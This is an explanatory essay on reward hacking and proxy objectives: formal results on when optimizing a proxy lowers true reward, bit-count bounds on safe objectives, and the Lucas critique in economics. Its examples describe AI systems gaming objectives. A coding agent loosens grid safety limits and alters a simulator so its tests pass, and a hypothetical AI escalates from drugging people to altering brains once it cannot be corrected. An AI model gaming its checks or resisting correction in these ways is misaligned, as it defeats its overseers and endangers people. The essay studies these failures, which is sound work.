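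The true reward ended below its peak in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 results. Each proxy was a mixture of the true reward and a random one. The figure depends on that method, which isn't how designers write reward functions. The other results are more informative about the theorem. A random mixture seldom ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, so most of these proxies must have been hackable. Yet in about four fifths of cases the true reward didn't fall, even at the highest optimization pressure tested.

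### Stopping early and what it costs

The geometry also yields a stopping rule. Suppose designers know that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ. At each step they divide the gain in the proxy by the distance the policy has moved, and they stop as soon as this ratio falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction vector. Up to that point, reward has been rising under every reward function within θ of the proxy, but continuing would lower it under at least one of them.

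In the example, sin 42° is 0.67. Relative to the proxy's length, the ratio is 1 on the first stretch but only 0.09 along the face, which is below 0.67. The rule therefore stops the optimizer when it reaches the face, where the true reward peaks at 6.84.

But the rule would stop at the same place if the true reward were 10 for long answers and 4 for short ones. That reward function is 31° from the proxy, well within the limit. Stopping at the face would give a true reward of 7.16, while continuing the optimization would have raised it to 10.

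In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall, with an average loss of between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward, depending on the environment. Karwowski and colleagues report a median loss of only about 0.1 per cent in environments with random transitions, where a minority of runs accounted for most of the loss, and a median above 40 per cent on the cliff grids.

The experimenters could calculate θ because they made both reward functions. A designer would have to estimate it, perhaps by asking experts to judge the true value of some policies. If the estimate is too low, the rule may not prevent the fall at all.

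### Proxies that correlate under a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider Skalse and colleagues' standard too strict, since almost no realistic proxy could meet it. They also want a definition that excludes reward functions nobody would choose as a proxy, such as the negative of the true reward. They argue that designers usually pick a measure with some ordinary range of behaviour in mind, so their definition starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. A reward function is an *r*-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is *r* > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits.

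Reward hacking then means that a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. A drop from the peak doesn't count if the true reward stays at or above the base policy's level. In a traffic simulation, average speed correlates with short commuting times as long as people drive normally. A system that maximizes average speed learns to block the on-ramps, which keeps the highway moving while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

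Their guarantee limits how much damage a policy can do while it stays close to the base policy. They measure closeness by the χ² divergence, the sum of (*q* − *p*)²/*p* over all pairs of state and action, where *p* is how often the base policy visits a pair and *q* is how often the new policy does. With gains in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)].

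To prove this, Laidlaw and colleagues consider the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. Under the base policy, that part has variance 1 − *r*², and a policy at a given χ² can shift its average by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Subtracting this maximum shift from the proxy gain leaves the gain that must come from the true reward.

The proxy gain can't exceed √χ², so the formula guarantees an improvement only if the policy's proxy gain is more than √(1 − *r*²) times the largest possible at that distance. This factor is 0.31 for a correlation of 0.95 and 0.87 for a correlation of 0.5. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, so √(1 − *r*²) is the sine of that angle. The condition is the same as Karwowski and colleagues' stopping condition, except that it uses a different measure of distance and applies to the whole move from the base policy instead of to each step.

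In that example, the correlation is 0.75 if the base policy uses long, short and no answers equally. The formula then guarantees a true reward of at least 5.97 at the face, where the actual value is 6.84. At the end it guarantees only 3.97, which is below the starting level. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) derives a tighter bound from the worst true reward that has the given correlation. This bound equals the actual values, 6.84 at the face and 4 at the end. But it guarantees an improvement under the same condition as the original bound, so it doesn't let designers identify any more policies as safe.

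The choice of divergence matters because making rewards rarer and larger can shrink the KL divergence without shrinking the χ² divergence. In the earlier Pareto example, two policies that pursued rare, enormous rewards had KL divergences of about 0.04 and 0.00007, but both had a χ² divergence of about 25. The theorem doesn't apply to that example, because a Pareto distribution of shape 2 has infinite variance, which makes the correlation undefined.

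The divergence should also cover the states a policy reaches, not only the actions it chooses in each state. A system that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time acts almost like the base policy, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a general guarantee.

Their guarantee doesn't cover a policy that enters states the base policy never visits, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad, so it can't certify an improvement that depends on entering those states. For any correlation below 1, they also construct an environment in which some policy improves both rewards, but the formula doesn't guarantee an improvement for any policy. A designer who relied on the formula there would avoid reward hacking but might have to keep the base policy.

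### From hackable to harmed

Skalse and colleagues conclude that reward functions learned from data are almost certainly hackable and therefore unsafe to optimize. This conclusion is close to the intrinsic view, but it doesn't follow from Theorem 1.

In the earlier case where long answers are worth 10, short ones 4 and no answer 0, the proxy still scores them 10, 9 and 0. This pair is hackable because a system that gives long answers 80 per cent of the time and no answer otherwise scores 8 on both measures, and switching to short answers only would raise the proxy to 9 and halve the true reward. But an optimizer that starts by choosing each option a third of the time never makes that switch. The true reward rises from 4.67 to 7.16 to 10, the maximum, and further optimization cannot lower it.

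Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They suggest measuring hackability in proportion to the probability that an optimizer encounters the policies in question. Their definition also treats undervaluing a behaviour the same as overvaluing it, although a behaviour with high true reward and low proxy reward is often harmless. A robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, so it matters little that its reward function would undervalue the discovery.

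*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies how the true reward changes as a method's single controlling number, such as the sample size, varies. It concludes that the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once, so even its theorem on the "inevitability of reward hacking" allows for a proxy that never does harm. The paper assumes only that the true reward is bounded, which isn't enough to guarantee this result for best-of-n, where the highest-scoring of n samples is selected. Suppose 10 per cent of outputs have a fairly high score and are good, one in a thousand scores higher and is bad, one in a million scores highest and is good, and the rest score low and are bad. The chance of selecting a good output then turns twice, rising from about 10 per cent with one sample to about 93 per cent with 30, falling to about 1 per cent with 5,000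 and rising again to about 99 per cent with five million.

An error can also do harm without lowering the true reward. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), if a bad output is likely at the start and the proxy gives it a mediocre score, training can stall near that output even though the proxy still scores the best output highest. Whether an error does harm therefore depends on where training starts as well as how the proxy ranks the outputs.

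The theorem doesn't cover the size of the harm. A proxy that is off by a thousandth on one room's value is hackable in the same sense as one that rewards leaving the house dirty. If every error is small, the earlier bound of 2ε still limits the final loss, even for a hackable proxy.

Theorem 1 counts against one form of the missing-variable view, because a proxy can include every attribute and still be hackable if its weights are slightly wrong. The view could still be right if some finite specification also has the correct weights, and in the theorem's setting one always does. With finitely many states and actions, the true reward is a finite table with one number for each state-action pair, and a copy of that table is unhackable. The theorem rules out a specification that is inexact but can never rank two policies in the wrong order. With a million states and ten actions, the exact table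 has ten million entries, and the theorem doesn't establish how many of them must be right for the harm to stay small.

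## How much a safe objective would have to say

If a proxy doesn't have to match the true reward exactly, designers need to know how much they can leave out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues informally that a strong optimizer will get around almost any list of prohibitions. A 2026 theorem frames the question in bits, and the answer ranges from a few bits to many terabytes depending on the assumptions.

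### Patching one plan at a time

In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines an AI system whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. After the programmers add computing power, it begins to plan how to give people heroin. They subtract 100 points for any plan that does this, and it switches to cocaine. They penalize every drug on the official list, and it starts designing a new one. They penalize giving people drugs by force, and eventually it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After one more penalty, it goes back to taking out the rubbish, and the problem seems solved. Later, when the system is too capable for anyone to edit its goal, it finds that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme amounts of natural opiates.

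Each penalty removes the plan with the highest score. The plan that then scores highest is often similar, because whatever made the first plan score well still raises the score.

The argument applies to systems that choose plans by their consequences, when there are too many similar plans to list and nobody can define the goal exactly. It doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, where a programmer can check that no other square serves the same purpose as the centre one, or to chess, where checkmate has an exact definition.

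People often respond to a new law in the same way, by finding a similar option that it doesn't cover. A reader of *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a forum post on the same problem, describes an example from AI. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, several times found a nearby strategy after the rules of a naval wargame were changed. These cases show that one patch may not be enough, but they don't show that every set of patches would fail.

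Yudkowsky accepts that a complete specification would end the sequence, because if a system had a full concept of what people value, an instruction to avoid low-value plans would exclude all the bad ones. But he thinks this concept contains far more information than a short description of it suggests. The word "poisonous", for example, is short, but the set of molecules it covers is very hard to describe. He therefore doesn't expect patches or labelled examples to convey the concept, and recommends limiting AI systems to approved kinds of plan. His argument depends on how much information a complete specification needs, which he doesn't estimate.

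### Agents that don't search for high scores

In the discussion below the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that adding penalties to a maximizer "looks totally doomed". He concluded that people should build systems that don't maximize an explicitly defined objective. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano's alternative, an agent guided by human approval, would probably also maximize over a large space of options.

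Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, makes a fuller case for a different kind of agent, using the example of a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. Suppose she could make him want her to rate his plans highly for hard work. As he gets cleverer, he learns what sways her judgement. She has a crush on his gym teacher, for example, so she rates plans that involve the teacher slightly too highly. He may eventually find an argument so persuasive that she would give him any rating he wanted. Suppose instead that she could make him want to work hard. He would still misjudge some of his plans, but he would have no reason to look for plans that he would misjudge.

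On this account, the failure comes from searching for the highest-scoring plan, so a simpler goal wouldn't prevent it. Turner argues that an AI system that searched all possible plans for the one a grader scored highest would exploit the grader's errors even if the goal were only to plant flowers. People usually compare only a few plans, and they survive most of their mistakes.

Critics answered that the mother's method of instilling the value may go slightly wrong. Her son might come to value difficult work, take harder and harder courses, and get worse and worse marks. Similarly, a system trained to value diamonds might come to value pictures of diamonds if some pictures earned rewards. Comparing only three plans wouldn't help much if a powerful process had already selected those three. Turner replied that an agent's values can be imperfect without causing disaster, but the exchange left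 open how imperfect they can be.

If Turner is right, a capable agent doesn't have to be a perfect maximizer. The strongest formal argument about safe objectives is about an agent that always picks the highest-scoring policy, so it might not apply to every capable agent.

### A designer, an agent and an unknown world

Marklund and colleagues model a designer who writes an objective and an agent that optimizes it. An outcome is a complete course of events, and its true reward lies between −1 and 1. The objective is consequentialist, meaning it scores outcomes and ignores the actions that led to them. By contrast, an objective for training a system to imitate people scores the actions themselves. The designer writes the objective before learning what the world will be like. The agent then learns exactly how the world works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

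They measure an objective by how many bits of information it contains about the true reward. A designer who conveys the objective in a fixed-length message needs at least that many bits, whether the message is code or human judgements for training a reward model.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its objective rewards few outages and good results in simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which the software triggers when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could add a rule against either trick, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many others to list in advance.

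An agent that acted at random would do far less damage, because it would rarely produce a change that engineers accepted. Marklund and colleagues define two reference values to capture this difference. The contemporary value is the best expected true reward of a policy that uses no information about the world or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, for example, would probably fall over and not get up. The primordial value is the best expected true reward from fully optimizing a reward function that contains no such information. A superintelligent robot that maximized the output of a random network might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable.

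Marklund and colleagues consider cases where the primordial value is near zero and the contemporary value is much higher. They set a safety threshold between the two and call any performance below it catastrophic.

### The minimum number of bits

An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the world could bring it about, averaged over the worlds that the designer considers possible. By Theorem 1, if optimizing an objective meets the safety threshold *V*, the objective must contain at least

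[*V* log<sub>2</sub>(*V*/*q*) + (1 − *V*) log<sub>2</sub>((1 − *V*)/(1 − *q*))] / *a*

bits about the true reward. Here *a* is the highest attainability of any outcome, and *q* is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward at the primordial outcome. The expression in square brackets, the KL factor, is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability *V* and one that lands heads with probability *q*. The theorem assumes that each outcome's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, and that the rewards are independent of what is attainable.

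A special case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose each outcome has a 1 per cent chance of being safe, and that safe outcomes have a reward of 1 and all others a reward of 0. Since no reward is negative, the standard deviation drops out of the formula and *q* is 0.01. Suppose also that we divide the outcomes at random into a million groups. Only one group will be attainable, and the designer doesn't know which, so each outcome has an attainability of one in a million.

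If a group is the attainable one, the agent will choose the outcome in it with the highest proxy score. If the proxy contains no information, this outcome is safe 1 per cent of the time. To meet a threshold of 0.5, the designer has to make it safe in half the groups. Identifying a safe outcome takes about 6.6 bits, because one in a hundred is safe, so doing this for half the groups takes an average of 3.3 bits per group. The designer needs about 1 bit less per group because it doesn't matter which half is safe. That leaves 2.33 bits, which is the KL factor. The rewards in different groups are independent, so the designer needs this many bits for each of the million groups, or 2.33 million bits in total. Concentrating the information on fewer groups doesn't reduce the total.

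Falling below the starting level requires a further assumption, which in the special case is that a random policy is more likely to be safe than a random outcome. If 60 per cent of policies are safe, an agent that knows nothing earns 0.6 on average, while one that perfectly optimizes an uninformative proxy earns 0.01. The skilled agent does worse because it steers away from the outcomes that most policies lead to.

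### From kilobytes to terabytes

The 2.33 million bits come to about 290 kilobytes, less than the text of a typical novel. A yes-or-no judgement conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.33 million judgements. Collecting that many would be expensive but possible, although real reward models may use their data much less efficiently.

The table shows the bound for other values of *q* and attainability, with the threshold still at 0.5.

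| Highest attainability | *q* = 0.01 | *q* = one in a million | *q* = 10<sup>−30</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 290 kilobytes | 1.1 megabytes | 6.1 megabytes |
| One in a billion | 290 megabytes | 1.1 gigabytes | 6.1 gigabytes |
| One in a trillion | 290 gigabytes | 1.1 terabytes | 6.1 terabytes |

Making every outcome a thousand times harder to attain multiplies the bound by a thousand, while making safe outcomes a thousand times rarer adds only about 5 bits per group.

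Marklund and colleagues say the amount of information required is prohibitive because they expect both factors to be enormous. For the coding agent, an outcome is a full record of future prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to describe. The agent is very unlikely to be able to bring about any single record, so the objective needs a contingency plan with perhaps millions or billions of safe outcomes. Multiplying the two gives millions or billions of terabytes.

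The estimate of terabytes per outcome is doubtful, because the KL factor depends on how rare safe outcomes are, and the length of a description doesn't determine that. If one record in 2<sup>100</sup> is safe, the designer can identify a safe one with about 100 bits by giving its position in an agreed random order, even if the record is a terabyte long. The KL factor is then only about 49 bits. It would reach a terabyte only if safe records were as rare as one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. Safe records may be that rare among all possible strings of characters, since nearly all of those are gibberish, but a designer doesn't need to rule out strings that the world will never produce.

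Low attainability is easier to defend. Suppose each record includes the results of 40 coin tosses that the agent can't influence. Then no record has an attainability above one in 2<sup>40</sup>, or about one in a trillion, and each further toss halves that limit. Real logs contain far more than 40 such chance events. But the designer doesn't care how the coins land, whereas the theorem treats each record's reward as unrelated to the others.

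### Outcomes that resemble each other

If rewards are independent, learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. A penalty for heroin would give no guidance about cocaine, and one record could be ideal and another terrible even if they differed by a single coin toss.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, Theorem 2, for outcomes that fall into known classes. All outcomes in a class have the same reward, and the rewards of different classes are independent. The formula stays the same, except that attainability now means the probability of reaching any outcome in the class.

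Counting classes instead of individual records can greatly reduce the bound. Suppose a class contains all the records that differ only in the 40 coin tosses, and the agent can reach any given class in one world out of a thousand. Counting each record separately gives a bound of about 320 terabytes, while counting classes gives about 290 bytes (2,330 bits).

Marklund and colleagues argue that generalization is unlikely to help this much. They consider a deterministic world in which, if one outcome in a class is attainable, all the others are too. The class is then no easier to reach than any of its members, and both theorems give the same bound. But the coin tosses violate this condition even in a deterministic world, because their result is fixed in each world and only records with that result are attainable. Irrelevant details that vary from world to world make single outcomes, but not their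 classes, hard to reach.

Theorem 2 also rules out generalizing from one class to another. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* asks whether an AI system given enough example patches could infer very different patches, such as a ban on imprisoning small children, without just learning to manipulate people. If it could, the information needed would depend on the length of the rule behind the examples. Identifying one rule on an agreed list of a trillion takes about 40 bits, however many outcomes the rule covers.

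More generally, no objective needs more bits than a complete description of the true reward. When rewards are independent, that description is as long as possible, with a separate entry for every outcome. Theorem 1 therefore assumes that values are complex, as Yudkowsky does, and derives from this how long a safe objective must be.

Cross and colleagues measure a proxy by how rarely it disagrees with the true values. In one of their examples, an AI system controls two railway switches, and two trains crash if both switches turn. A proxy can be right about three of the four settings and still give the crash the highest score. With 30 switches, there are about a billion settings, and a proxy that is wrong about only one can still score a crash highest. For continuous worlds, they prove that some proxy leads to the worst possible state however small the permitted disagreement. Their proof adds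 a thin spike to the true values at the worst state, and they concede that such a proxy is "not particularly natural". They prove only that a bad proxy exists at every level of accuracy, whereas Theorem 1 covers even the best proxy of a given length. But Theorem 1 relies on the assumption that rewards are independent, which makes every outcome a potential spike.

### Objectives that stay fixed

Most of the bound in the special case comes from the designer not knowing which outcomes will be attainable. A designer who first learned which group was attainable would need 2.33 bits instead of 2.33 million. The objective could also be much shorter if the agent were powerful enough to bring about any outcome, because the designer could name a single good one. So in this model, more power makes a safe objective shorter if it makes more outcomes attainable. In Yudkowsky's story, new options create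 a need for new patches, so the theorem isn't quite a formal version of his argument.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that agents could learn people's preferences during deployment. The designer could give feedback while watching the agent act, and the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of and infer those preferences from its surroundings. When this would prevent catastrophe is still an open question. As with the regular proxy updates in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the correction has to come before the harm, and the agent must not resist it.

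The theorem also depends on how the agent breaks ties. Suppose the proxy gives every outcome the same score, so it contains no information. If the agent then picked a policy at random, it could earn the contemporary value, which is at or above the safety threshold, and the theorem would be false. Marklund and colleagues exclude this case by having the agent break ties by taking the first attainable distribution of outcomes on a fixed list, and then a policy that produces it.

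A designer might prefer an agent that does nothing when there is a tie. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point to each of 10,000 safe outcomes and nothing to any other. Specifying this proxy takes about 8 kilobytes in the special case, far less than the bound. About 1 per cent of the time, one of these outcomes is attainable and the agent brings it about. Otherwise it does nothing. If doing nothing is safe 60 per cent of the time, the expected true reward is 0.604, slightly more than the 0.6 from always doing nothing. This design resembles Yudkowsky's proposal to allow only approved plans.

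However, the design is fragile because chance events make almost every outcome possible. An agent that maximized its expected score would accept any risk for a one-in-a-billion chance of an approved outcome, since even that chance gives an expected score above zero.

### A weaker optimizer

Theorem 1 assumes an agent that knows the world perfectly and always finds the best policy. In Theorem 3, Marklund and colleagues limit the optimization. The agent starts with equal probabilities on all the policies that look best without any information. It then multiplies each policy's probability by *e*<sup>λ × proxy score</sup> and rescales the results to add up to one. A larger λ means more optimization pressure.

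The theorem requires that some of the starting policies sometimes turn out better than others. Then for any limit on the number of bits, however low, there is a proxy within that limit and a λ above zero for which the expected true reward exceeds the contemporary value. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law.

The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus independent noise. Under slight pressure, the noise is as likely to favour a worse policy as a better one, so on average only the true-reward term matters. Suppose two starting policies are worth 0.4 and 0.6, and the designer can't tell which is which. The proxy is a tenth of the true reward plus standard normal noise. The expected true reward starts at 0.5 and at first rises by 0.001 per unit of λ, even though the proxy provides only about 0.00014 bits of information about which policy is better.

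The guaranteed gain may be tiny, and the theorem doesn't specify which λ to choose, a difficulty it shares with early stopping. If the assumptions of Theorem 1 also hold and every policy is an equally good starting guess, enough pressure on a proxy shorter than the bound takes the expected true reward below the safety threshold, as the intrinsic view predicts. But a proxy longer than the bound might be safe at every level of pressure, so the theorems limit how short such a proxy can be without ruling out that adding the missing variables would work.

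Many AI systems have fixed parameters after training and don't explicitly optimize anything when people use them. Marklund and colleagues note that some researchers worry these systems will still behave as if they were optimizing an objective. They don't settle when such systems are safe. If Turner's alternative is possible, some of these systems could be highly capable without behaving like the agent in Theorem 1.

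### What counts as a catastrophe

Later in 2026, the same researchers proposed a different definition of catastrophe in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). An early version of their work on consequentialist objectives had defined catastrophe relative to the expected performance of a highly competent agent with an unrelated goal. They now call that definition problematic because it depends on what such an agent would do in a given environment, which isn't obvious.

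The new definition also uses two reference values. The baseline value, *V*<sub>0</sub>, is the expected true reward if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value, *V*<sub>⊥</sub>, is the expected true reward of a course of events that comes from the simplest possible probability distribution and has nothing to do with what the designer wants. Performance *V* is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

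*V* ≤ η*V*<sub>⊥</sub> + (1 − η)*V*<sub>0</sub>.

In the worked example, people gradually move the state of a 48-by-48 grid towards a desirable square. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which about 4.1 comes from progress people have already made and 3.7 from what they will do next. The orthogonal value is zero. An agent that reduced the value to 3.9 would undo half of this benefit, making its performance 0.5-catastrophic. A fall to 7.7, comparable to a robot knocking over a vase, would be only about 0.013-catastrophic.

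Theorists more often measure loss against the best possible result. By that measure, as in Neth's world of happiness and beauty, a loss could be either a disappointing improvement or actual harm. Marklund and colleagues also reject the worst possible result as a reference, because it is what a malicious agent would produce. They illustrate the difference with Minecraft, a computer game in which players build cities out of blocks. Filling the world with random blocks would destroy a city that someone had spent years on. A malicious agent could do worse by building whatever the designer most detested, such as a city of giant spiders if the designer had a phobia of them. The usual worry about proxies concerns agents that are indifferent to what people want, so the random blocks are the better comparison.

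What counts as simple depends on the programming language. In Python, a program that gives every Minecraft world the same probability needs only 12 symbols, not counting the standard opening and closing code. Marklund and colleagues argue informally that no program that short could describe a desirable city, though they admit that someone could invent a language in which the best city had the shortest description.

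The change of definition makes little difference to the bit counts under the assumptions of Theorem 1. The theorem assumes that rewards are unrelated to what is attainable, so optimizing an unrelated goal gives the same average reward as picking any outcome without looking at its reward. But one of the paper's examples casts doubt on this assumption. People evolved on Earth to depend on the oxygen in its air. They have also spent a long time changing the world to suit themselves, and every attainable future starts from the world as it is now. Attainable outcomes are therefore probably better than a random sample of conceivable ones, at least when the agent can't change things like the atmosphere.

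## When the policy changes the relationship: the Lucas critique

A proxy can match every past observation of the goal and still fail, because acting on the proxy changes how the two are related. This can happen even if the designer left nothing out of the historical relation. A regime change occurs when a policy changes the relation it relied on. Garrabrant's causal and adversarial types both include examples, but economists have studied the problem longest and have also tested how often it happens.

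### British money targets

Goodhart worked at the Bank of England, where economists had used data from the 1950s and 1960s to estimate how much money people wanted to hold at different interest rates. They found that people held less when rates rose. In September 1971 the authorities scrapped their ceilings on bank lending and planned to control the money supply through interest rates instead. But without the ceilings, banks began to compete for large deposits by paying market rates. A general rise in interest rates now raised the return on deposits too, so people had less reason to move their money elsewhere.

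Broad money, which includes these deposits, grew by roughly a quarter in both 1972 and 1973, while total spending in the economy grew by about 12 and 15 per cent in those years. Spending per pound of broad money therefore fell by nearly a fifth over the two years.

Inflation then reached about 24 per cent in 1975. Many economists concluded that broad money was still a good early sign of inflation, and from 1976 governments published targets for it. In 1980 the target was 7 to 11 per cent growth, but broad money grew by nearly 20 per cent. Inflation nevertheless fell from 18 per cent in 1980 to under 5 per cent in 1983. By 1986, spending per pound of broad money was about a quarter lower than in 1980.

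The clearest regime change in this history came from a scheme the Bank of England introduced at the end of 1973, which penalized banks if their interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks responded by guaranteeing bills through which companies could lend to each other directly. These bills served much the same purpose as a deposit and a loan, but they didn't count as money. When the scheme ended in June 1980, the lending returned to the banks, and broad money rose by about 5 per cent in July alone.

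The rest is harder to attribute to the targets. Britain abolished exchange controls in 1979, and banks moved into mortgage lending soon afterwards. Both changes would have affected how much money people held even without a target. Broad money had become a poor guide to inflation, but the 1980s don't show a proxy collapse, since inflation fell even though the government missed its monetary target.

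### Buying lower unemployment with inflation

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas argued that this kind of failure threatened nearly all the statistical models that governments then used to choose policies. His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the historical tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high.

Suppose that unemployment, in per cent, is

6 − ½ × (inflation − expected inflation).

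Unexpected inflation lowers unemployment, for example because firms mistake a general rise in prices for higher demand for their own products. Suppose that for many years people have expected inflation of 2 per cent, and actual inflation has varied a little around that. An economist who plots the data finds that the line unemployment = 7 − ½ × inflation fits every past year exactly. The line predicts that a government can reduce unemployment from 6 to 4 per cent by letting inflation rise to 6 per cent.

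The table shows what happens if the government tries this and people expect each year whatever inflation was the year before.

| Year | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Unemployment predicted by the old line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

The policy works for one year. In the second year unemployment is back at 6 per cent and inflation is three times its starting level, so the country is worse off than if the government had done nothing. To keep unemployment at 4 per cent, the government would have to raise inflation to 10 per cent in the second year and 14 per cent in the third. If it instead returns inflation to 2 per cent, as in the table, unemployment rises to 8 per cent for a year.

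The economist could not have avoided this by looking for a variable that improved the fit, because the fit was already perfect. Expected inflation had always been 2 per cent, so its effect was part of the constant 7, and no regression on those years could have separated it out.

Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, sets out the general argument in symbols, with λ for the policy rule and θ for the parameters that describe how everyone else behaves. Economists used to estimate θ from past data, change λ, and calculate what would follow. Lucas argued that θ is a function of λ, because people take the policy into account when they decide what to do. Changing λ therefore affects the economy both directly and through θ(λ), and the old calculations included only the direct effect.

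### Models built on preferences and technology

Economists responded by specifying more in their models, which they began to build from parameters they expected to survive a change of policy, such as how willing households are to postpone spending or how much firms can produce with given inputs. To evaluate a new policy, the modeller works out what people would choose if they knew about it. The versions most common in central banks are called dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models.

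In the Phillips curve example, the equation that contains expected inflation does this. If inflation is 6 per cent every year, people come to expect it, and the equation correctly predicts unemployment of 6 per cent. It would be just as correct if inflation were 20 per cent every year. Including expected inflation is the remedy that follows from the missing-variable view, and it works completely in this example.

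However, the ½ in that equation may also depend on policy. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, use a standard model in which each firm has the same fixed chance of adjusting its price in any quarter. That may be reasonable if inflation is always near 2 per cent, but firms have much more reason to revise their prices when inflation is 20 per cent. If they revise them more often, an inflation surprise will have less effect on employment. If the ½ falls to ¼, for example, surprise inflation of 6 per cent reduces unemployment only to 5 per cent, even in the first year. A modeller could derive the frequency of price changes from the cost of making them, but would then have to assume that this cost doesn't depend on policy.

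There is evidence that such parameters change. Hurtado, in *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, asks whether a DSGE model would have given 1970s policymakers fundamentally different advice from the Phillips curves they used, and finds that most of the model's parameters drift. Rudebusch lists three studies that rejected parameter stability in models designed to be immune to Lucas's argument. Lubik and Surico add that many DSGE models describe the central bank by a fixed rule instead of modelling how it makes decisions, which may leave them open to the same criticism.

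Parameter drift is evidence against assuming that parameters stay fixed when policy changes just because economists have labelled them "preferences" or "technology". It doesn't prove that policy caused the change, since parameters can also appear to drift when the model is wrong in some other way.

### Did the old relations break?

For two decades after Lucas's paper, most economists accepted the argument, but few tested it. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and recorded the evidence each gave. They found virtually no evidence that supported the critique.

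Much of the evidence against the Lucas critique came from tests of super-exogeneity, in which a researcher finds a period when policy changed and checks whether the equation for people's behaviour changed too. If the equation stayed the same, the effect Lucas described was either absent or too small to detect. Ericsson and Irons illustrate such a refutation with British demand for money, the kind of relation whose failure had prompted Goodhart's remark. Whether a relation appears to break can therefore depend on how economists write the equation.

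A later review, *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), statistically combined the published results and concluded that support for the critique vanishes once one discounts models with questionable specifications. This is weaker evidence against the critique than it seems, because the review also attributes the apparent support to how the models treat expectations, and Lucas was warning about models that treat expectations badly.

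The tests may also be unreliable. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, simulated an economy in which a change of policy had a large effect on behaviour, then applied the super-exogeneity test to the simulated data. The test could not detect the effect in samples as small as those economists usually have.

Rudebusch objected that Lindé's simulated economy doesn't behave much like a real one, and ran a similar experiment with a model fitted to American data. People in the model look ahead and know the central bank's rule. After 120 quarters, the rule changes by about as much as the Federal Reserve's did around 1980, and the simulation continues for another 120 quarters. Rudebusch then fitted a simple model without expectations to the simulated data and tested whether that model's parameters had changed, repeating this 5,000 times for each combination of model and rule.

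The test would report a change 5 per cent of the time even if nothing had happened. When policy changed, it typically did so about 6 per cent of the time, and never more than 16 per cent. The changes were also economically small. When people looked ahead only moderately, the estimated effect of last quarter's output on this quarter's ranged from 1.08 to 1.14 across six policy rules. But the result depends on how strongly the economy responds to policy. When Rudebusch roughly doubled the effect of interest rates on spending, the test reported a change up to 45 per cent of the time.

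Lubik and Surico dispute the conclusion. According to the estimates they follow, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in the 1970s by less than inflation rose. Borrowing then becomes cheaper in real terms as inflation rises, so expectations of high inflation can be self-fulfilling. Rudebusch had raised the estimated responses to avoid this case, because the method required a stable economy. In Lubik and Surico's simulations, switching from a weak response to a strong one changes people's behaviour, but it also cuts the typical size of the unexplained shocks by about half. The standard test assumes that these shocks stay the same size, and it performs badly when they don't.

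The table shows how often the tests detected the change in their simulations. Again, 5 per cent is what one would expect by chance.

| Change in the response to inflation | Quarters before and after | Test | Output equation | Inflation equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak to strong | 82 and 61 | Standard | 3% | 9% |
| Weak to strong | 82 and 61 | Corrected | 17% | 45% |
| Weak to strong | 150 and 150 | Corrected | 12% | 78% |
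| Strong to stronger | 82 and 61 | Corrected | 16% | 23% |

They then applied both tests to American data from 1960 to 2005. The standard test found no change in the output or inflation equations. The corrected test found a change in both. A further analysis dated the changes to 1983 for output and 1981 for inflation, soon after the central bank changed its behaviour in 1980. The timing fits Lucas's argument, although other things changed in the American economy in those years.

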